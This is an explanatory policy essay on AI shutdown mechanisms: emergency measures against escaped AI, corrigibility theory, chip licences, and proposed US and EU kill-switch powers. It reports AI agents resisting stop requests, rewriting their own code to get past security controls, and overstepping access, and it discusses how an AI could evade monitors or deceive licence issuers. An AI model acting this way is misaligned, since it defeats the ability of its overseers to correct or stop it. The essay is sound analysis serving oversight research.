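*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or cut network connections. Class 2 measures shut down essential services such as electricity, which could interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water for billions of people.

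The cheaper measures work best soon after a system escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short window before the system has set up copies elsewhere, when authorities still know which machines it depends on. Once many modest copies are running on cloud servers and household devices, Class 1 measures may miss some of them, because authorities can shut down only the equipment they can find and control.

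Cutting the electricity also requires knowing where the copies are running. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware when nobody can stop the software. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so copies could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. Even at a known site, cutting grid power may not work at once. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

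*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat: shutting down the internet, using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight it.

#### Cutting the internet

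No one can switch off the whole internet, because it has many alternative routes and no central control. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it.

- **Routing:** The largest networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those networks are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.
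- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the DNS, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Shutting the servers down would stop most lookups after about a day. An AI could still use numerical addresses, as Emotet did.
- **Physical connections:** Disabling the ten to twenty busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

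Shutting down domain names could also restart old malware. Any remaining copy of WannaCry with a working kill switch would no longer reach the domain that stops it, so it could start encrypting files again.

None of these measures would stop copies that are already running, because each has its own weights and needs no connection to keep working. But they would make it harder for the copies to coordinate and spread. Cutting the fastest links would slow the transfer of weights much more than short messages. At 20 megabits per second, the larger Qwen model takes 13 hours to send, while a one-kilobyte instruction takes a fraction of a second. The delay would be shorter for smaller models.

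Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage, since banks, emergency services and the control systems for power and water depend on it. The people hunting for the remaining copies would also have to work without it. During the Morris worm outbreak, administrators who disconnected their networks could no longer receive emailed instructions for stopping the worm.

#### Nuclear explosions and counter-AI programs

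A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps enough to protect the computers inside, and damage to power grids could severely hamper the human response. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is workable.

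The third option is to release a program that either hunts down the rogue AI or multiplies until it uses up the computing power the AI needs. The second kind would deliberately overload machines that people rely on, as the Morris worm did by accident. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter program would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, so people could lose control of it too. Both kinds are still speculative, and nobody knows whether they would work against a capable AI.

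#### Making sure it is safe to reconnect

Containing an AI does not remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities restore the network while copies remain, the danger could return to almost its earlier level, as happened with Code Red after its pause. The weights could also lie unused on household devices until a person or another program started them again. Authorities could bring data centres back in a restricted mode first and check them before allowing normal use, but household devices would be much harder to check. Replacing the equipment would be safer but far more expensive.

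Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and emphasizes prevention and planning between countries before a crisis. Gruetzemacher also recommends making food, medicine and power supplies better able to withstand an emergency shutdown. This would reduce the harm from a shutdown, and officials who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to order one in time.

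## Switches that the AI system itself could affect

WannaCry could not notice or alter its own kill switch, and people had to edit the file to produce versions that ignored it. An AI agent that can write to the files it runs from may be able to delete a check on its own. It may also have a reason to, since it can't finish its task once stopped. This is the biggest weakness in the comparison with malware. *The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise argues that AI differs from ordinary engineered systems because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

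In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that all seven models they tested sometimes failed to obey authorised requests to stop, about 1 to 4 per cent of the time.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Guan and colleagues had not told their AI worm to improve its own code, but it sometimes rewrote that code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. On some occasions, this got it past local security controls. They do not describe any attempt by the worm to avoid a shutdown, but an agent that edits its code to complete a task could remove a stop check in the process.

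They concluded that a safeguard on a machine the agent controls can't count as a security boundary. Enforcement has to sit where the agent has no privileges, meaning no permission to change anything. The worm's targets were virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. The worm could take full control of a simulated computer, but the safeguards ran outside it, in four layers:

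- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it.
- A stand-in for the internet supplied only files that the researchers had saved beforehand.
- Blocks on the laboratory's own servers closed the remaining routes out.
- A cryptographic check prevented anyone from starting the worm outside the test network by accident.

Other software continuously monitored these layers and repaired any that failed. The filter blocked traffic by default, so leaving out a rule would have confined the worm more tightly. With WannaCry, by contrast, a blocked connection caused the worm to run.

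However, what an agent can reach may change. When OpenAI's ExploitGym agents gained administrator access to some of the company's servers in July, they would have been able to reach any stop control on those servers.

Developers can keep a switch separate from an agent by putting it in the services the agent uses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for services that check those credentials, but it would not stop a copy of the agent that needs no credentials.

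Even a switch that an agent cannot touch does nothing about an attack unless something triggers it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic had specially designed these attacks, so the figures may not apply to everyday misbehaviour.

Outside controls also depend on whoever owns the hardware, and a thief who runs a stolen model is unlikely to install them. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that would give an AI system no reason to resist shutdown.

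### Why a machine might resist

The usual argument is that an AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. A machine built to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so keeping people away from the switch helps it fetch the coffee. The same is true of almost any other goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument needs further assumptions. An AI system may have several goals, one of which might be to respect people's wishes. Staying switched on could help with one goal and conflict with another, so the system's behavior depends on how it weighs them. He adds that a catastrophe would defeat many goals, which makes it harder to show that a system would resist shutdown in order to cause one. If he is right, resistance is not inevitable, and whether it happens depends largely on which goals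 developers manage to give the system.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a machine whose only goal is to benefit a particular person. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to that person. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, but the machine is unsure. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
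- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

A person who makes no mistakes will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), meaning whichever of U and 0 is larger. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of either:

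E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the probability the machine assigns to each. The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without asking. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does best by leaving its off-switch working, because the person's decision contains information the machine lacks.

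### Human error and overconfident machines

Suppose the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14e, which falls below 0 once e exceeds about 43 per cent. The table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but varies the probability the machine assigns to the good outcome.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
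|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, a machine that expects too many errors switches itself off, which is safe. In the other rows it bypasses the person, which is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

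The machine may be overconfident and act when it should wait. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good when the correct figure is 60 per cent, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine will act at once, which has an expected value of −2, although waiting for the person's decision would have been worth 5.3. Making the machine doubt everything does not solve the problem, because a machine that is less sure than its evidence warrants also makes worse choices. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

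Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might mishear "yes" as "no", which has the same effect as a human error. He adds that the machine might not value the answer at all. For example, if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome, it may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. He also notes that nothing in the design of today's AI models obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected value. The off-switch game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about how a current chatbot will behave.

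The game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files for its user. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks first, the result is worth 1 on average, because the user has to decide without knowing which version the code suits.

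The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. Old code on the wrong system merely fails, while new code could crash the computer. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking the user, even though they share the same goal and the user makes no mistakes.

If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to the user. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make it best for the assistant to defer less often.

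### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a system corrigible. In their example, a system has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist when its makers try to stop it from drugging people. The system is unsure which drug to use, but its makers' mistake was the goal itself.

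"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) sets five requirements for an AI system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent the press, and should not try to cause it. Any new systems it builds should also obey the button, or they could keep running after the original system stopped, like the malware that Emotet had installed. In all other respects, the system should do its normal work.

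Rewarding the system for shutting down can give it a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the system expects a reward of 10 from continuing its work. If the reward for shutting down is 4, it gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes as the work goes well or badly.

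A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward continually so that the two outcomes stay equal. Soares and colleagues show that the version they examined has two faults:

- **Neglect of other machines:** Imagine a system that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the adjusted reward compensates it for any loss.
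- **Pressing the button after bad luck:** Suppose a coin toss will give the system 10 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of carrying on, given no press, is 10. The reward for shutting down rises to match, and the system expects 10 however the coin lands.

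Soares and colleagues also object to penalties for tampering with the button, because a system that already gains from resisting shutdown would then have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to compete with the heater in a toaster that burns bread.

Shutting down is also hard to define. If the system on the building site stops its machinery at once, it might endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle a half-finished structure, parts of the system must keep running for hours or days.

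"Corrigibility" reported in 2015 that no known design met all five of its requirements. Thorstad argues that later solutions greatly reduce performance. He also suggests that an agent can want to continue and still be willing to stop. His dog wants to eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An AI system might similarly prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. But the system would also need to have no interest in avoiding the request. A dog that drops things when asked could still learn to eat them where its owner can't see.

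### Automatic shutdown by a system that seeks it

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers making shutdown the AI system's main goal. Its ordinary work would come second, as the best thing it could do while unable to reach its off-switch. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, a fairly weak inner one and an outer one made as strong as possible, with the off-switch just outside the inner one. A system that became capable enough to worry its designers would escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off before it could escape the outer one.

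One possible trigger is a public website that shuts the AI system down the first time the system visits it. WannaCry stopped in much the same way when it reached a working website. But in this design the AI system would be looking for the website, so it would have no reason to delete the check.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions that would make this safe:

- Before a system gains any dangerous ability, it gains some lesser ability that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
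- Progress is gradual enough that developers test a system at that intermediate stage.
- That system does press the switch immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

*The Law of Stop* objects that no engineer can supply the last of these. Conitzer acknowledges the problem too, noting that developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the system back on. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they restarted their tests in early July.

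The third assumption is also doubtful for current models, because their behavior depends on more than their instructions. A model trained to finish every task might delay its shutdown until it had finished the work.

Soares and colleagues had warned that a system with a strong incentive to shut down might do harm to make people press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposed such systems before Conitzer did, argues that its approach can overcome this problem. Conitzer's design is meant to make the switch easier to reach than any harmful alternative, but the designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability.

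Even a harmless shutdown could come at a bad time, because people might have relied on a system for years before it found a way to the switch. Conitzer suggests using escape puzzles that a system solves either straight away or never. People could also go back to an older model, but if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had made the escape possible, the older model might be able to escape as well.

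### Chips whose permission to run expires

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can delete an expiry date from the software around it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed putting the date in the hardware. Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks for a licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and the module would stop the chip from working without a current key.

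An expiring chip licence is a kill date that the issuer has to keep postponing. Stuxnet's developers fixed its dates before release, whereas the issuer could decide at each renewal whether to extend the licence. Nobody would have to find the copies of a model or send them a stop signal, and the model's own goals would not matter. The module would also follow the principle that Guan and colleagues adopted, provided that software running on the chip could not alter the module.

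CNAS was thinking mainly of export controls and of chips reaching buyers who are not allowed to have them. Many of the necessary parts already existed in 2024. The iPhone, for instance, uses similar features to block unauthorised apps. But chip makers had not generally designed them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to close the gaps. A first version could arrive sooner through an update to the chips' built-in software.

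The licence was still only a proposal when Axios described it in September 2026. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats it as a future option for governments and AI developers. Researchers have since proposed a stronger design with thousands of separate checks on each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one of them.

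Licences would probably leave out a lot of hardware. Chips already in use might never get a secure module, and CNAS wanted the system mainly for data centres. Smaller models can already run on consumer graphics cards. Licences would therefore limit the largest models most, because they need data-centre chips.

An AI system trying to keep running could also target the issuer, by stealing the key that signs the licences or deceiving the staff who approve renewals. The chip would also need a reliable way to measure time, since some copies of Sobig.F kept running after their expiry date because of wrong clocks.

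A longer licence gives engineers more time to fix an outage but delays a deliberate shutdown. If a licence lasts 30 days and chips renew it every day, a chip could run for almost 30 days after the issuer refuses to renew it. Engineers would have the same amount of time to repair the issuer's servers after an accidental failure before any chips stopped. With a one-day licence, the issuer could stop a dangerous system within a day, but a day-long outage would stop every chip. Even one day would be slow against a model that copied itself as quickly as the one in the Palisade experiment.

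A licence that lapsed by mistake could do more harm than the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Fable 5's users could switch to another model, but a blocked chip can't run any model. A hospital and a criminal renting time on the same chip would both lose access. If many data centres renewed their licences through one issuer, one clerical error or software fault could stop them all at about the same time, including those running the tools engineers would use to fix the problem.

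Losing the signing key would be worse, because licensed chips would all stop as their licences ran out, and the issuer might have no way to restart them. Conficker, by contrast, kept running when nobody used its key.

Issuers could reduce these risks by spreading out the expiry dates, keeping a backup key and warning owners well before a licence lapses. They could also allow a grace period for hospitals and other essential services, but this would give an AI system running on those chips the same extra time.

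## Who may order an AI shutdown, and how misuse could be prevented

Anyone who could reach a piece of malware's off-switch could use it, whatever its author had planned. A stranger stopped WannaCry by registering a domain, and Sekoia gained control of PlugX for $7, while Conficker's signed updates kept out everyone without the key. Neither open access nor exclusive control suits an AI system that millions of people use, and a switch that only the developer can use does not help if the developer has not noticed the problem or refuses to act.

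Organisations other than the developer can often shut down an AI system. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that different organisations control the chips, data centres, networks and software that an AI system needs. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. In July, Hugging Face lacked even the first piece of this information, because it did not know whose models had broken in.

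Several governments now have or want the power to order an AI shutdown. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers are proposing kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The most detailed proposal specifies some of these points.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

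Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies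 and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define the last of these, which presumably includes the software around a model, such as the tools an agent uses, since stopping inference would already halt the model itself.

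The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match how severe and immediate the risk is, though the final rule might not include them. These measures could include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it temporarily, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but not to monitor their models. The reporting rule would not have helped in July, when OpenAI did not know what its models were doing.

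### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
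- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A credible risk of an incident is not enough for an order. But three of the four kinds of incident can occur before anybody is hurt, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster.

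A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and the records of what the model did, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken shutdown reversible, and the records provide the kind of evidence that Flame's operators destroyed when they removed their malware.

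The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime, so that a company can't keep a dangerous system running just by appealing. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order, so a mistaken shutdown would continue until the Secretary or a judge ended it.

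Fines run to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more each day than the higher fine, but it would probably still comply, since the department could ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

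### Would an escape during a test count?

None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers would have less reason to look for dangerous behaviour if each discovery could lead to a shutdown order.

But the Hugging Face incident began in such a test. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the incident as evidence that safety planning can't rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Yet it is unclear whether their bill would cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles to coverage: the testing exclusion and the fact that OpenAI had not released the model.

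The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, so anything its agents did there arguably happened outside the test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and included everything the agents did. The first argument seems better to me as a matter of common sense, but the wording allows either.

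The bill also might not cover the unreleased model, because it defines a covered company by the technology it offers to others and earned money from in the previous year. If that test applies to each model separately, the bill would miss unreleased models and every new one. Fable 5, released in June 2026, could not have qualified before 2027. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, so a court might apply the test to a company's AI systems as a whole.

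The department could settle that question when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill does not let it update the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion, for instance by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Copies the bill could not reach

The bill would do little about copies of a model outside covered companies. A company that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a "hosted service" or anything similar, and even if the bill covered it, the company could not stop copies on other people's machines. The bill might cover a cloud company that ran an open-weight model for customers, if the company earned enough from doing so, and that company could shut down the copies on its own servers. The bill would not cover someone who stole a model. Smaller models, such as those that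 copied themselves in the Palisade experiment, probably cost far less than $100 million to train.

In an August interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued for passing the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. These are the models a shutdown order can reach, since their developers keep the weights.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If the bill does not pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats, who will then control the chamber, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

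The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations in those areas, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill, another House bill and a September executive order by California's governor, all about AI kill switches.

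### The European Commission's recall power

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 93* of the Act lets it ask a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies can be fined for not complying with these requests.

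| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | US Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Condition | A covered incident outside testing | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Area | Not limited by the bill's text | EU market |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In committee | In force |

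Three per cent of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion. Alphabet would have to defy an American order for well over a year to owe that much.

Christoph describes recall as the most extreme step in a series that starts with requests for documents and continues with evaluations of the model. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk, but not before it can demand a recall. The Commission may also discuss the problem with the company first and make the company's promises binding instead. This could avoid an unnecessary recall, but it would be slow in an emergency.

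So far the Commission has moved cautiously. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Next Web could not establish whether the AI Office had used its new powers, because the office publishes nothing about their use (*OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Staffing may also be a limit, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

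The European power has much the same gaps as the American bill. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had never put on the market. The Commission also could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

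### The legal dispute over the June order

The American government has already shut down a model without a law written for the purpose. In June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not publish the order or its legal basis, so lawyers had to work out the likely authority themselves.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) and Rozenshtein both cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which seems an awkward basis for an order about software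 flaws.

The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Whether this applied to Fable 5 depends on what the government was controlling, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The **weights** fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so this reading would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

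The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes an answer from the model that helps somebody build a hacking tool. The rules would not obviously justify blocking harmless answers as well. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate harmful answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

Applying the order to any use of the model matches Anthropic's description of it but has the weakest legal support. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

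Rozenshtein calls the government's legal theory plausible but the facts unclear. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the government had known about them before the release.

Some also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation. After the June order, the defence secretary publicly celebrated that decision. But two weeks later OpenAI limited a new model at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

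The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the June order, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and the bill excludes testing. But the bill does not prevent a government from using export controls instead. If Congress wants the bill's conditions and appeals to protect companies, it will have to prohibit this use of export controls or add similar protections to it.

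### If an attacker reaches the switch

A switch that can turn off a widely used model is an obvious target for criminals and hostile states. In 2024, academics who proposed letting regulators remotely disable AI chips also warned of this risk, Slashdot reported.

The American bill largely avoids the problem because it gives the government no technical switch. An official sends an order, and the company's staff carry it out. An attacker could forge an order, but the staff would discover the forgery if they telephoned the official.

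*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that this is too slow. The group wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once, and suggests there could be an international switch too. It worries that reaching and persuading the right people at a company could take days. The June order took about seven hours from letter to shutdown, with no special equipment. A direct line to on-call staff at each company would probably shorten that without creating a new target for attackers.

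If a technical switch exists, several people could share control of it. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one key in a given year, and each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Keys needed | Attacker can trigger a shutdown | Key-holders can't trigger one when needed |
|---|---|---|
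| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three keys out of five is much better than requiring a single key on both counts, and losing one key does not permanently disable the switch. But the chances are not independent if all five people keep their keys in the same company's software, or if one network failure cuts them all off.

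Shared control of AI shutdowns is still only an idea. Slashdot mentions a related proposal for several parties to approve risky training tasks. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consult two other officials, but neither can block a shutdown order, so the Secretary effectively decides alone.

Outside evaluators could test shutdown controls by attacking them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's monitoring this way for three weeks and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched, according to Axios.

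### If a government misuses it

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control broadly enough to allow this. Read literally, the definition could cover a sales chatbot that exaggerates a product's merits to close a deal, since its developer did not intend that goal. The bill requires a proportionate response, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

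A law that ties the shutdown power to conditions someone outside the government can check would be better than no law. The June order shows that the danger of misuse exists even without one. Shortly before the order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process.

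Shutdown orders could also expire, perhaps after two weeks, unless a judge renewed them. American courts already set time limits on the warrants that let the FBI remove malware, and the PlugX operation used nine successive warrants. The government could still act at once in an emergency, but it would have to justify a long shutdown to a judge. A judge who doesn't understand the evidence might let a necessary order lapse.

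It would also help to publish orders, leaving out technical details that attackers could use. The American bill requires a report to Congress but not to the public, and it exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws. The European rules are somewhat more open to the company concerned. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that lets a company see the file and respond in writing before the Commission fines it. The regulation covers evaluations and fines, so it is less clear what a company could demand before a recall.

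Secrecy can protect companies as well as governments. In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress about its plans for automatic shutdowns but did not give them the logs of the July incident. The American bill would let the department subpoena such records.

### If people depend on the model

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents an extreme version of the objection about dependence. A milder version of the danger is real, because a hospital or power company that had built a model into its daily work could fail when the model stopped.

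Supporters of the bill expect a switch to make people more willing to rely on AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, in a statement from Lieu's office. He may be right, but then using the switch would cause more disruption over time, as more important services came to depend on the models it shuts down.

The best protection against misuse is to stop as little as possible. Feldgoise and colleagues write that a network operator can block one address or many, and that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. They also compare AI switches to the automatic safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants, where emergency shutdown is an established practice. For AI agents, MuleSoft's product can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios. But a narrow stop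 works only if the operator knows which part to stop, and Anthropic did not know this in June.

Services can also keep a backup. Fable 5's users had one in June because Anthropic's older models stayed online, though that was as much luck as planning. An older model from the same company may share the fault that led to the shutdown, or the shutdown order may cover it too. A better backup for a hospital would be a model from another developer or a procedure that needs no model.

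A backup that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed, so companies should rehearse shutdowns. A developer could switch off a model for a small share of volunteer customers at a quiet hour, see which of their services fail, and repeat the exercise with more customers after the problems are fixed. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require drills. The June shutdown was probably the closest thing to a full-scale drill.
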